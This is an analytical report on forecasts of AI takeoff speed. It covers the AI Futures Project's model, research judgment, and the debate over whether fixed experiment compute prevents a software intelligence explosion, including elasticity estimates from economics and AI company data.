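The table uses the values above to show what happens if a laboratory's coding labor grows while its experiment compute and judgment stay the same. The last column shows what happens if every researcher's judgment then rises from the median to the 99.9th percentile.

| Coding labor | Research speed, same judgment | Research speed, 99.9th-percentile judgment |
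|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.7 |
| 32 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 14 |
| Unlimited | 20 | 74 |

In the AI Futures Project's model, fully automating coding speeds up research by far less than the maximum of 20-fold. Research speed rises so slowly with coding labor that reaching even half the maximum would take nearly two billion times today's coding labor. In the August 2026 version, the AI Futures Project puts the median speed-up in coding at 32-fold when AI fully automates it. Research then goes 1.8 times as fast if this means 32 times as many coders, or about 3 times as fast if it means coders who work 32 times as fast.

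Judgment matters more because it keeps improving as software does. In the December model's median case, doubling effective compute multiplies judgment by 2^0.248, an increase of about 19%. Ideas also get harder to find, with an exponent β of 0.315. Judgment alone makes software progress accelerate only if the judgment exponent is larger than β, a condition the AI Futures Project calls a taste-only singularity. In the median case it is smaller, so each doubling of judgment takes 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or about 1.2, times as long as the last.

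Progress can still be very fast. The next table shows how much software efficiency would improve in a year if it had been doubling every six months before coding labor jumped. Compute stays fixed, and coding labor doesn't change after the jump.

| Coding labor after the jump | Judgment stays fixed | Judgment improves with software |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6-fold | 10-fold |
| Unlimited | 1,400-fold | 6 million-fold |

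The second row is an extreme case that ignores the time needed to train new models and any limit on how good software or judgment can get. But it shows that a company could gain several orders of magnitude in a year without a taste-only singularity. In the first row, better judgment adds less than a factor of two in the first year, because experiments are still slow and software has had little time to improve.

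### Takeoff speed under other settings

The AI Futures Project ran the December model many times with parameters drawn from Lifland's estimates. A taste-only singularity occurred in 38% of the runs. In 17%, progress accelerated at least as sharply as in AI 2027's median forecast, where each doubling took about 70% as long as the last.

In 26% of the runs, AI went from automating all coding to superintelligence in less than a year, and in 43% it did so in less than three years. Lifland raised these figures to 30% and 60% in his personal forecast. The model leaves out AI's effect on chip design and production, and companies might also move to kinds of research that need less compute.

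According to the reader's summary, the length of takeoff depends most on how quickly AI's judgment improves. Takeoff can also take more than six and a half years if the estimated slowdown from losing compute is large enough, or if the estimated maximum gain from unlimited coding labor is low enough. In Davidson's 2023 analysis, experiment compute wasn't among the seven most important inputs, but he stopped measuring at full automation.

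Settings that seem to concern only the arrival of automated coding can also change what happens afterwards. The December model predicts that date from the time horizon, which is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that AI can complete. A commenter noticed that takeoff lasted 2.7 years if each doubling of the time horizon took 90% as much progress as the last, but more than four years if every doubling took the same amount. One of the modelers replied with further runs:

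| Settings | AI automates coding | Superintelligence | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 99% as much progress as the last | January 2040 | March 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| The time horizon currently doubles every 9.5 months | December 2039 | February 2044 | 4 years 2 months |
| Highest time-horizon requirement; each doubling takes 95% as much progress | July 2038 | August 2042 | 4 years 1 month |
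| The same, with a current doubling time of 6 months | August 2040 | November 2044 | 4 years 3 months |

All four combinations delay automated coding until about the same time, and takeoff then lasts about equally long in each. The modeler attributed this to compute growing more slowly by then. He said the settings also change how efficiently AI codes when takeoff begins, but guessed that this mattered less. A company that automates coding while its compute is growing quickly reaches superintelligence sooner, even with the same assumptions about substitution.

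### The 2026 updates

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. In August, the AI Futures Project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier again.

The August update adds extrapolations of AI company revenue and of the speed-up that AI gives to coding to its earlier method, which used only time horizons. All three methods predict similar dates. Kokotajlo's simplest version assumes that AI currently makes coding 2 times as fast, that the gain above 1 doubles every five months, and that full automation corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain would then grow from 1 to 19 in about 21 months, reaching full automation in the spring of 2028. Brendan Halstead, who contributed forecasts for the first time, gave a 60% chance of automated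 coding by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

These forecasts assume that AI progresses as fast as technically feasible, without government intervention to slow it. Anyone who expects regulation or voluntary pauses would therefore expect later dates. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its earlier forecasts had been unclear about this assumption.

In August, the model began simulating the training run of the leading AI system, because a company has to train a new model before it can benefit from many software improvements. This makes very fast takeoffs less likely. That month, Lifland and Halstead also chose values that make AI's research judgment improve faster, which speeds up takeoff. They did so after looking at early results from a test of research judgment by P-Zero Research.

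The next table shows how much these choices matter. The last column gives the December formula's result for each forecaster's values, with everything else set to Lifland's December medians.

| Forecaster | Rate at which AI's judgment improves | Best researcher's judgment relative to the median | Length of each doubling of judgment relative to the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.21 |
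| Lifland, August | 2.3 | 4 | 1.07 |
| Halstead, August | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.92 |
| Kokotajlo, August | 3 | 4 | 0.89 |

Lifland's values imply a gradual slowdown, and the other two imply acceleration. With Kokotajlo's values, the earlier example with unlimited coding labor reaches infinite software efficiency in about seven months, but with 32 times today's coding labor it takes more than six years. So even with values that imply a taste-only singularity, a fast takeoff requires something else, such as more compute or much more coding labor.

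Halstead also made his own adjustments to the length of takeoff. He gave a 25% chance that unknown delays would prevent AI from advancing in less than six months from automated coding to matching top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He also shortened the longest takeoffs, because the model leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up chip production.

### Criticisms and replies

A critic in the forum discussion questioned whether judgment is a general ability. He argued that researchers develop it by running experiments and seeing the results, and that it becomes outdated as research moves into new territory. Textbooks and expert advice might give AI a good start, but they can't replace new results. If he's right, judgment depends on experiment compute too, and multiplying judgment by the output of the CES function overstates how far a company can get on fixed hardware. That would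 undermine the main reason the model allows research to get past a compute limit.

Another commenter doubted that the formula for judgment holds far beyond the human range. He calculated that an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher would have about 50 times the median judgment. One of the modelers replied that the full model includes limits that slow this growth. He also cited, with "a huge grain of salt", a survey with 12 responses in which the gain per standard deviation was about the same near the top of the human range as across the upper half. The survey gives some support for the formula among people but is little evidence about AI at nine standard deviations.

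The same commenter asked whether the CES function remains valid with extreme amounts of labor, since superhuman researchers might find ways to use less compute per experiment or coordinate better than people do. The modelers agreed that AI and human labor should ideally have different penalties for working in parallel. They also agreed that averaging everyone's judgment may undervalue the few top researchers who set a company's direction. They had planned to change this but ran out of time.

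The model also fixes the shares of compute that go to training, experiments and AI coders. A commenter asked why a company wouldn't choose the best split. A modeler replied that he expected the fixed shares to affect the results less than other modeling choices, and that the best split was hard to identify. For example, a company that wanted the most capable AI by the end of the year might spend all its compute on experiments first and then switch entirely to training. He suspected that moving chips between experiments and AI coders would improve the model's results, which would mean the fixed shares waste some compute.

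METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes the complexity of the AI Futures model, which has 33 parameters compared with 8 in METR's alternative. The AI Futures Project had already answered similar complaints by pointing to its sensitivity analysis and to the five settings that matter most. If compute and algorithms keep improving at current rates, METR's median date for automating more than 99% of AI research is late 2032. In most of METR's simulations, research output rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035, and this doesn't require full automation of coding or superhuman judgment. But the simulations rely on continued growth in compute, so they can't show whether better judgment would be enough on fixed hardware.

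## The argument that fixed compute prevents a software intelligence explosion

Some researchers doubt that AI could keep accelerating its own progress on fixed hardware, however good its judgment became. In early 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett mainly argued in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* that AI would create most of its economic value by doing ordinary jobs. In a few paragraphs, they also argued that automating AI research alone probably wouldn't speed up AI progress dramatically. Tom Davidson responded to those paragraphs in April 2025, in Forethought's research note on compute bottlenecks.

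The argument needs four premises:

1. Software progress requires experiments as well as ideas, and experiments use compute.
2. Research labor and experiment compute are complements, so more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of the other.
3. They are about as hard to substitute for each other as labor and capital are in other industries.
4. Compute stays fixed while software improves.

If all four hold, any acceleration soon ends.

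Erdil and Barnett supported the first two premises by comparing AI with other kinds of software. AI had the fastest growth in compute for experiments and the fastest software progress, both increasing about 3 to 4 times a year. They acknowledged that this coincidence can't show how well researchers could make up for missing experiments. They also noted that programmers had automated much of their own work, first with code libraries and then with AI tools, without any dramatic acceleration in science. By their own account, this is only indirect evidence about labor and experiments.

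For the third premise, Erdil and Barnett used a 2014 estimate by the economists Oberfield and Raval that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7. Erdil and Barnett wrote that this value would make a software explosion "fizzle out after less than an order of magnitude of improvement in efficiency".

### Whether acceleration would end that soon

Erdil and Barnett gave no derivation for the claim. Davidson wasn't sure where it came from, but he reconstructed it from the maximum research speed. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.43, which with α = 0.5 limits research to 5 times today's speed. Davidson rounds ρ to −0.4 and gets 6. But a speed limit alone doesn't show how far software improves before acceleration ends.

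If the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to software efficiency and α = 0.5, the growth equation implies that acceleration ends once efficiency has risen by a factor of (r − 1)^(1/|ρ|). The table gives that factor for several values of r, without adjusting r itself for compute.

| r | ρ = −0.43 (manufacturing) | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | No acceleration | No acceleration | No acceleration |
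| 2.5 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 58 |
| 3 | 5 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 13 | 243 | 59,000 |

The claim therefore holds if r is below about 3.7. Most estimates are well below that. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's central estimates for three areas of AI run from 1.2 to 1.9.

At those values, though, the argument works without the manufacturing elasticity. With α = 0.5 and r below 2, the weight on compute is enough to prevent acceleration even at ρ = 0. Ho and Whitfill make this point in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They guess that compute accounts for about two thirds of research spending, which in a Cobb-Douglas function divides the returns to labor by three and puts all their estimates below 1. The argument is weaker if compute has a lower weight. With α = 0.3 and r = 4, software growth would accelerate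 under the manufacturing elasticity until efficiency had risen more than 90-fold.

Software can also improve a great deal without accelerating. In the earlier example, a laboratory suddenly gets a thousand times as much research labor. With the manufacturing elasticity, its research would become only 4.5 times as fast, but efficiency would still rise about 50-fold in the first year, compared with 4-fold the year before. Erdil and Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger against an explosion than against a few years of unusually fast progress.

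### Whether progress has to go through large experiments

Davidson listed his objections roughly from least to most important, and the last is to the first premise. In a CES function with a negative ρ, the scarcest input limits research output, however much the other inputs grow. Davidson argued that only one of the routes to better AI has to work, and that some may need little compute. Researchers might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better ones, build better tools around existing models, or use AI systems to produce data for training their successors.

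Even a minor route of this kind could matter. If a tenth of today's software progress comes from work that needs no experiments, and λ is 0.5, a thousand times the labor would make that work 32 times as fast. It would produce 3.2 times as much progress as all of today's research, no matter how much limited compute slowed the other nine tenths.

The best reply is that researchers may not get far with ideas that need little compute. The easy ones will run out too, and people have already had good reasons to look for them. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post from May 2025, describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, supplemented by small tests. The team found that developing and validating the largest advances took a lot of compute, and that researchers couldn't simply scale them up from smaller versions. But people made those advances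 while compute was growing quickly. Researchers with much more labor and no new chips would have stronger reasons to look for advances that need less compute.

Better training data might be one source of further progress. Epoch AI's 2026 post *The least understood driver of AI progress* attributes much of the recent improvement in software to better data, and raises the possibility of an explosion driven by better training environments, the simulated tasks on which AI systems practice. But nobody knows how much compute it takes to find out which data help, or whether the benefits depend on the size of the model.

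### Whether other industries are a guide

Most economic estimates measure what happens within a year or so when labor increases and capital doesn't. Davidson objected that labor and capital seem easier to substitute for each other over longer periods, and that a Cobb-Douglas function (ρ = 0) fits long-run growth well. He cited a hypothesis from the economist Charles Jones that businesses eventually invent production methods suited to whatever they have in abundance. A factory may need decades to do this, but Davidson suggested that fast-thinking AI researchers might reorganize their work in days or weeks.

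They could reassign tasks that quickly, but inventing a way to do AI research with less compute requires experiments to find out which small tests predict the results of large ones. The long-run record also comes from economies in which capital kept growing, so it isn't a direct test of what happens when one input stops growing.

Davidson added that labor could in principle replace compute completely, since enough AI researchers could do a neural network's arithmetic themselves, though he called this a toy example. It wouldn't help on fixed hardware, because AI researchers also run on chips and would use far more computation to do the arithmetic by thinking than the experiment would need.

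Research may be a better comparison than manufacturing. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) estimates the elasticity between research workers and research capital in the United States from 1968 to 2019. It measures output by patent applications and counts research equipment of every kind, including computers, as capital. The estimated elasticity is 0.7 to 0.8, significantly below 1, which corresponds to a ρ between −0.43 and −0.25. If α is 0.5, this implies a maximum speed between 5 and 16 times today's.

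The sample covers five decades, which weakens Davidson's objection about short-run estimates, although a fit to a long series can still partly reflect short-run responses. His objection that economists observe only small changes in the ratio of inputs applies more strongly. Research capital grew by 3.4% a year and research labor by 2.1%, so capital per researcher roughly doubled over the period. A software intelligence explosion would instead reduce compute per researcher by several orders of magnitude.

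Davidson was right to distrust the extrapolation, but the uncertainty is no reason to expect a higher ρ. Researchers would presumably start with the easiest ways to save compute, so as compute became scarcer, replacing it could get harder and ρ could fall.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity from AI companies' own data instead of borrowing a value from another industry. They used 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages during those years. With an elasticity of 0.7, a tenfold fall in its relative price should lead a company to use about 5 times as much compute per worker, which would halve spending on compute relative to wages. Instead, companies spent a growing share on compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58, a value at which there is no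 maximum speed.

When Whitfill and Wu assumed that research depends on the number of near-frontier experiments, which have come to require more compute, the same data gave −0.10. Elasticities can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At an elasticity of zero, extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments. Both results rest on rough data. For example, they assumed that every company's research compute was always one third of its training compute. Their results don't particularly support 0.7, but they don't refute the argument that compute would stop an explosion.

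### Smarter and faster researchers

Economists' estimates describe what happens when an employer adds workers. Davidson objected that AI researchers would also get smarter and think faster, which should help more in research than in a factory. He cited the survey of eight researchers behind AI 2027 and concluded that ρ should be higher for AI research.

Raising ρ is an awkward way to represent better judgment. In the AI Futures Model, better judgment instead raises the maximum speed directly. Learning ten times as much from each experiment would raise the manufacturing ceiling from 5 to 50, about the same effect as raising ρ from −0.43 to −0.18.

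A skeptic can accept the mechanism but doubt that its effect is large, because judgment may depend on seeing experimental results. Faster thinking also does not shorten a training run.

### Accepting a low ceiling

The objection that most influenced Davidson's own range for ρ is that nearly all the economic estimates he had heard of imply maximum speeds he found too low. He considered a maximum below 10 implausible and one below 30 "kinda implausible". With α = 0.5, these thresholds correspond to a ρ of about −0.3 and −0.2 respectively.

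Davidson based this on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers about how they could use unlimited help to get more from the same chips. He contrasted AI research with a washing-machine factory, where extra thought would produce much smaller gains and there is no equivalent of a small-scale experiment.

Davidson acknowledged that a skeptic could accept a low ceiling on the speed-up, and thought the position worth exploring. It could mean that trillions of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only 5 times as fast, which sounds strange at first. Davidson and Houlden's later distribution implies about a one-in-three chance that 900 times the research labor makes software progress less than 5 times as fast. The skeptic's claim is of the same kind, but stronger because it covers unlimited labor.

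A manufacturing elasticity doesn't always imply a ceiling as low as 5. If α, the weight on compute, is 0.3, it implies a ceiling of about 17, and a ceiling of 30 at that weight corresponds to a ρ of −0.35. Intuitions about the maximum speed therefore can't determine ρ unless α is known. Someone who shares all of Davidson's intuitions about what AI researchers could achieve might still choose a ρ outside his range.

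Even a low ceiling on research speed would leave room for large changes. Research at 5 times today's speed would fit five years of research at today's pace into each year, though this is slower than forecasts of an explosion.

### Whether the scarce input is really fixed

The fourth premise is partly true by definition, because a software intelligence explosion happens without additional hardware. Erdil and Barnett expected AI to eventually help expand the supply of chips, but only after companies had deployed it widely in the semiconductor industry and probably in much of the rest of the economy.

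Davidson argued that the number of experiments can grow even when the number of chips is fixed, because more efficient software lets researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Labor and experiments then grow together, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and the argument fails at any value of ρ. This objection works only if experiments don't have to get larger as the largest training runs do.

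### From elasticities to a probability

Davidson concluded that ρ most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. The table compares his range with the estimates.

| Source | σ | ρ | Maximum speed if α = 0.5 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oberfield and Raval | 0.7 | −0.43 | 5 | Data on US manufacturing |
| Growiec and colleagues | 0.7 to 0.8 | −0.43 to −0.25 | 5 to 16 | Data on US research |
| Whitfill and Wu, compute as the input | 2.58 | 0.61 | No limit | Sparse data on four AI companies |
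| Whitfill and Wu, near-frontier experiments as the input | About 0 | Toward minus infinity | 1 | The same data |
| Economic estimates Davidson had heard of | 0.45 to 0.87 | −1.2 to −0.15 | 2 to 100 | Secondhand |
| Davidson's preferred range | 0.83 to 1 | −0.2 to 0 | 32 to no limit | Judgment |

Davidson's range is not based on measurement. It is a reasonable judgment about how AI research differs from other work, but its lower end, 0.83, is close to the upper end of Growiec and colleagues' estimates, 0.8. The two positions are closer than a disagreement over whether compute bottlenecks matter would suggest. Davidson also thought that ρ = 0, the value assumed in his earlier work with Eth, was probably a bit too high.

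He gave a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, effective training compute would grow by five orders of magnitude in less than a year without more hardware, which was his definition of an explosion. He called the numbers very tentative and didn't calculate them from a distribution over ρ. He concluded that compute bottlenecks might well stop an explosion after a few orders of magnitude but probably wouldn't prevent its early stages.

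The next table shows how much this forecast depends on the value of ρ within his range. It gives the time the laboratory takes to improve its software by five orders of magnitude after its research labor suddenly increases a thousandfold, again with α = 0.5, λ = 1 and software that had been doubling every six months. An r of 4 corresponds to β = 0.25, and an r of 2 to β = 0.5.

| ρ | Time if r = 4 | Time if r = 2 |
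|---|---|---|
| −0.43 | 10 years | 90 years |
| −0.2 | 2 years | 17 years |
| −0.1 | 5 months | 3 years |
| 0 | 1 month | 3 months |

With r = 4, the laboratory meets Davidson's definition if ρ is above about −0.15, but ρ must be much closer to 0 if r = 2. Both ends of his preferred range are consistent with a fast start, as he said, but only one leads to the explosion he defined. This makes his probability of at most 40% easier to understand, since he also thought ρ might be below −0.2.

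### What the skeptics concede

Erdil and Barnett thought the comparison with other industries was enough to treat an explosion as unlikely by default, but they didn't claim to have ruled one out. They knew of no good estimate of how labor and experiments combine in AI research, and accepted that the elasticity might be 1 or higher.

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, published three weeks after Davidson's note, Erdil (2025) still expected shortages of experiment compute and real-world data to prevent a software explosion. But he called his arguments "not very strong" and thought an explosion was about as likely as not if they failed. He gave roughly a 10% chance that, for at least a few consecutive months in the next decade, algorithms would improve ten times as fast while the stock of compute no more than doubled.

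Erdil's 10% and Davidson's 10–40% are probabilities of different events. At the 3- to 4-fold annual progress that Erdil and Barnett reported, three months at ten times the usual pace would improve software about 15- to 30-fold, far less than Davidson's 100,000-fold. But Erdil's event has a deadline, which makes it less likely. He gave only about a 30% chance that AI would be able to do all remote work within ten years, and didn't expect AI research to be much easier to automate than remote work as a whole. If the acceleration can come only after full automation, his 10% implies about a one-in-three chance given that automation arrives in time. So Erdil and Davidson disagree partly about when AI will be able to do the research, not only about how much compute would then limit it.

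The 2026 Epoch AI post, which presents its writer's own views, puts about 15% on five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year, which is almost exactly Davidson's event. The writer expects strong compute bottlenecks but doesn't think they are strong enough to rule out an explosion. The writer does consider an explosion less likely than before researching the post, because so much of the measured software progress may depend on larger training runs.

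The same post estimates current software progress at about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. At tenfold a year, gaining five orders of magnitude in a year requires only 5 times the current pace. Even the manufacturing ceiling would nearly allow that if ideas didn't get harder to find. If software instead doubles every six months, the same gain requires more than 8 times the current pace. People who agree on how much compute limits research can therefore still disagree about the chance of an explosion because their estimates of current progress differ.

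A commenter on the post objected that experiment compute would obviously be a bottleneck, and that AI 2027 and the AI Futures Model already assume this. Epoch AI's writer replied that the useful question is how much compute limits change the probability of a defined outcome, such as five orders of magnitude in less than a year. Most of the 2025 dispute was also about the size of the effect, since Davidson never denied that limited compute slows research.

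Economists writing in 2026 have mostly left the question open. Cunningham and colleagues list experiment compute as a possible bottleneck if it strongly complements AI's abilities. They also estimate that the feedback from AI to AI research isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration by itself, although it seems to be getting stronger. Tadepalli notes that experiment compute could be a strong complement to research labor, but leaves the question to future work.

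In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Davidson, Eth and many co-authors describe the evidence on compute as mixed. They accept that, on the limited data available, a software explosion isn't possible if experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. They don't know whether experiments do need this, and suggest that further research might make it possible to learn more from small experiments.

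## Whether experiments must grow with the largest training runs

Davidson's claim that better software lets the same chips run more experiments depends on how large an experiment has to be. Modelers have counted experiments by physical compute, by effective compute, and by the number of near-frontier experiments, whose size is a set fraction of the largest current training run.

Suppose a laboratory's largest training run takes 100,000 chip-days (a chip-day is one chip working for one day). Its researchers test ideas on models that take 1% of that, or 1,000 chip-days each. They have a million chip-days a year for these experiments, enough to run 1,000. The laboratory then makes its software twice as efficient without getting more chips.

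Measured in physical compute, as in Davidson's 2023 model, the researchers have the same million chip-days as before.

Measured in effective compute, their supply has doubled. A model that took 1,000 chip-days to train now takes 500, so the laboratory can run 2,000 experiments on models as capable as the old ones. Davidson uses this count, and so assumes that researchers can still learn as much from models of that ability after the laboratory has built a more capable one. Davidson also assumes that software progress reduces the compute needed for training as fast as it reduces the compute needed to run AI researchers. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat these as separate kinds of efficiency, since a faster way to generate text, for example, may not reduce the compute needed for training.

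The number of near-frontier experiments hasn't changed if the laboratory uses its better software to train a better model with the same 100,000 chip-days. A test that has to be 1% as large as that run still takes 1,000 chip-days. Whitfill and Wu define the number as

E = x × (research compute ÷ training compute)

where x measures how well researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. It is 1 if they need full-size runs, and 100 in this example because runs of 1% are enough. Software efficiency cancels out of the ratio, because it raises effective research compute and effective training compute equally.

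If a laboratory's hardware stays fixed, so do its physical compute and the number of near-frontier experiments it can run. The two change differently only when hardware grows. For example, a laboratory that doubles both its research compute and the size of its largest training run has twice the physical compute, but it can't run any more near-frontier experiments because each one now needs twice as much compute.

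### The conditions for acceleration

In a Cobb-Douglas function, research input is E^α × L^(1−α), where E is now the number of experiments, whichever way they are counted. If hardware is frozen and AI researchers do the work, labor L grows in proportion to software efficiency S.

If E is fixed, research input grows as S^(1−α). The growth equation then gives a growth rate proportional to S^(λ(1−α)−β), which rises with S only if r(1−α) is above 1.

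If E grows with effective compute, research input grows as S^α × S^(1−α) = S, the same as when research needs only labor. Progress then accelerates if r is above 1, whatever the value of α.

The table applies these conditions to r = 1.2 and α = 0.5, with λ = 1 and a first doubling of software efficiency that takes 12 months. An r of 1.2 is the lowest of Ho and Whitfill's three central estimates. (Davidson and Houlden's r of 1.2 is a different quantity, because it already allows for the weight on compute.)

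| Experiments counted by | Progress accelerates if | Value here | Fifth doubling | First ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | r(1−α) > 1 | 0.6 | 30 months | 35 years |
| Effective compute | r > 1 | 1.2 | 7.6 months | 6 years |
| Near-frontier experiments | r(1−α) > 1 | 0.6 | 30 months | 35 years |

The condition r > 1 applies for any value of ρ because experiments and labor grow together. Whitfill and Wu's stricter condition for an elasticity below 1 therefore applies only if the supply of experiments is fixed.

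The truth could lie between the extremes, with the compute needed per experiment falling more slowly than software efficiency rises. In the Cobb-Douglas example, progress accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency increases the number of useful experiments the laboratory can run by at least 59%. If ρ is negative, experiments eventually become the limiting input, and sustained acceleration requires an increase of at least 78%.

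A company could also keep its best model at the same level of ability and use better software only to reduce the compute needed to train and run it. Its largest training run would shrink as software improved, near-frontier experiments would shrink with it, and the condition would again be r > 1. The company would have a fast-growing number of AI researchers, but they wouldn't get any smarter. It could later use all its chips to train a better model, but it would have done no experiments near that level.

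### Whitfill and Wu's data

Whitfill and Wu's two estimates of σ, one for physical compute and one for near-frontier experiments, use the same data, which cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all through 2024. These periods total 25 company-years, two fewer than the 27 in their main regressions. On either count, most of the data come from DeepMind and OpenAI.

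| Quantity | How they measured it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | Headcounts from PitchBook, a business database | Includes staff who do no research |
| Wages | Financial statements of DeepMind for 2014–2023 and OpenAI for 2016–2018; otherwise job postings, salary websites and news reports | For the other years, they had to estimate pay from a single grade of researcher |
| Price of compute | Cost of renting chips from the company's cloud provider, per operation | They partly guessed which chips each company used |
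| Training compute | Epoch AI's estimates, added up for each company's notable models of the year | In years without a major model, they reused the previous year's figure |
| Research compute | One third of training compute | The ratio comes from one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024 |

They assumed that each company chose the cheapest mix of labor and compute for the research it wanted to do. A CES function then implies

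ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

where K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The near-frontier version adds a term for training compute T:

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1−σ) × ln(T)

In both versions, each company has its own constant, which absorbs lasting differences between companies.

The next table gives the main estimates and robustness checks. The standard errors in parentheses allow for uncertainty in the underlying data, except in the last row.

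| Data or method | σ with physical compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 (0.66) | −0.10 (0.42) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards, 16 observations | 1.49 (0.63) | −0.77 (0.57) |
| DeepMind only, 11 observations | 2.30 (0.81) | −0.01 (0.42) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.12) | −0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

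Two standard errors on either side of the main estimates give ranges of about 1.3 to 3.9 and −0.9 to 0.7, which fall on opposite sides of 1.

Whitfill and Wu say that all their checks give qualitatively similar results. This is true of the near-frontier column, but the other column is less consistent. Its σ can't be distinguished from 1 in the data since 2020, and falls to 0.89 with the alternative compute prices. That corresponds to a ρ of −0.12, well inside Davidson's preferred range.

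### Why the same budgets give opposite answers

Both versions use the same figure for a company's spending on research compute, but they differ on whether what it bought became cheaper or more expensive. Operations on a chip became much cheaper, so if compute is measured in operations, its growing share of spending looks like a company buying more of it because the price fell, which implies that labor and compute are substitutes. Near-frontier experiments became much more expensive, because training runs grew faster than prices fell. If compute is measured in those experiments, the same growing share looks like a company paying more for something it couldn't replace with labor.

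Suppose that over several years the price of compute per operation falls tenfold while wages stay level. An AI company's workforce and software efficiency each grow tenfold, and its largest training run and research compute each grow 1,000-fold. Compute per employee has then risen 100-fold after a tenfold fall in price, which implies an elasticity of substitution between compute and labor of 2. But a near-frontier experiment now uses 1,000 times as much compute, so it costs 100 times as much. The company runs a tenth as many of these experiments per employee, which implies an elasticity of 0.5.

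The next table repeats the calculation for other growth rates of research compute.

| Growth in research compute | σ by physical compute | σ by effective compute | σ by near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-fold | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold, the same as training runs | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 10,000-fold | 3 | 2 | 0 |

In the first row, spending on research compute and the wage bill both rise tenfold, and all three counts give an elasticity of 1. Their results differ more the further compute spending outgrows the wage bill.

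Whitfill and Wu couldn't observe how research compute grew, so they assumed a fixed ratio of research to training compute, which makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data. They say their near-frontier estimate could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, cite the later estimate for OpenAI in 2024, which makes the ratio about nine to one instead of one to three. An error of the same factor every year wouldn't affect σ, but nobody knows whether the ratio was stable.

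The fixed ratio also weakens an argument for preferring the near-frontier version. Whitfill and Wu reason that if physical compute were the right measure, adding training compute to the regression shouldn't change σ, yet it changes σ a great deal. But their figures for research compute are just training compute divided by three. Adding training compute therefore puts the same numbers on both sides of the equation and leaves only the changes in headcount to explain, which would change σ whichever version was right.

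The data show fairly directly that training budgets grew faster than wage bills. Estimating an elasticity from them also requires assuming how research compute changed and which way of counting experiments is right, and 27 observations of quantities that mostly rose together can't test either assumption. By September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues had called the 2025 findings inconclusive and said it was unclear whether research needs more experiment compute as training runs grow.

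### Whether near-frontier experiments became scarce

Davidson anticipated the objection that only near-frontier experiments matter, and gave two replies in Forethought's note. The first is that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use an ever smaller fraction of the laboratory's compute. The second is that, over the previous decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments. He argued that algorithmic progress should have slowed if these experiments were a true bottleneck, and that it had not.

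Suppose the compute used in the largest training run grows fivefold a year and the world's total compute grows threefold. The number of near-frontier experiments the world could run would then fall by 40% a year. If it could run 1,000 at the start, it could run only 6 after ten years.

The size of the fall depends heavily on the growth rates. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown 4- to 5-fold a year since 2010 and that the total stock of AI chips now grows about 3.3-fold a year. If those rates had held for ten years, the number of possible experiments would have fallen by a factor of 7 to 64, instead of 165.

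Steady progress doesn't show that scarcer experiments had no effect, because other inputs grew as well. In a Cobb-Douglas function with α = 0.5, research labor has to grow by 67% a year to make up for a 40% annual fall in experiments, and faster still if ideas are getting harder to find. Staff at the leading companies recently grew two- to threefold a year, according to estimates collected by Cunningham and colleagues. That would have been enough to keep research input rising, unlike the 20% annual growth in computer vision researchers that Davidson used in 2023.

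Davidson's reply is much stronger against Whitfill and Wu's near-frontier estimate. With an elasticity near zero, no amount of hiring could have made up for the lost experiments. Even with the manufacturing elasticity of 0.7, if the number of near-frontier experiments had fallen by 40% a year for ten years while staff doubled every year, research input would have dropped to about 3% of its starting level. Nothing like that happened, so either labor can replace near-frontier experiments to a fair degree or these experiments did not become so scarce.

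Near-frontier experiments may not have become scarce for the leading companies. Davidson's comparison uses the whole world's chips, but a leading company can run as many of these experiments as before if its research budget grows as fast as its largest run. The estimate for OpenAI in 2024 implies enough compute for up to about 900 experiments, each 1% as large as that year's final training runs combined. A company with that much compute is hardly short of near-frontier experiments, so its progress is little evidence of what would happen if it were.

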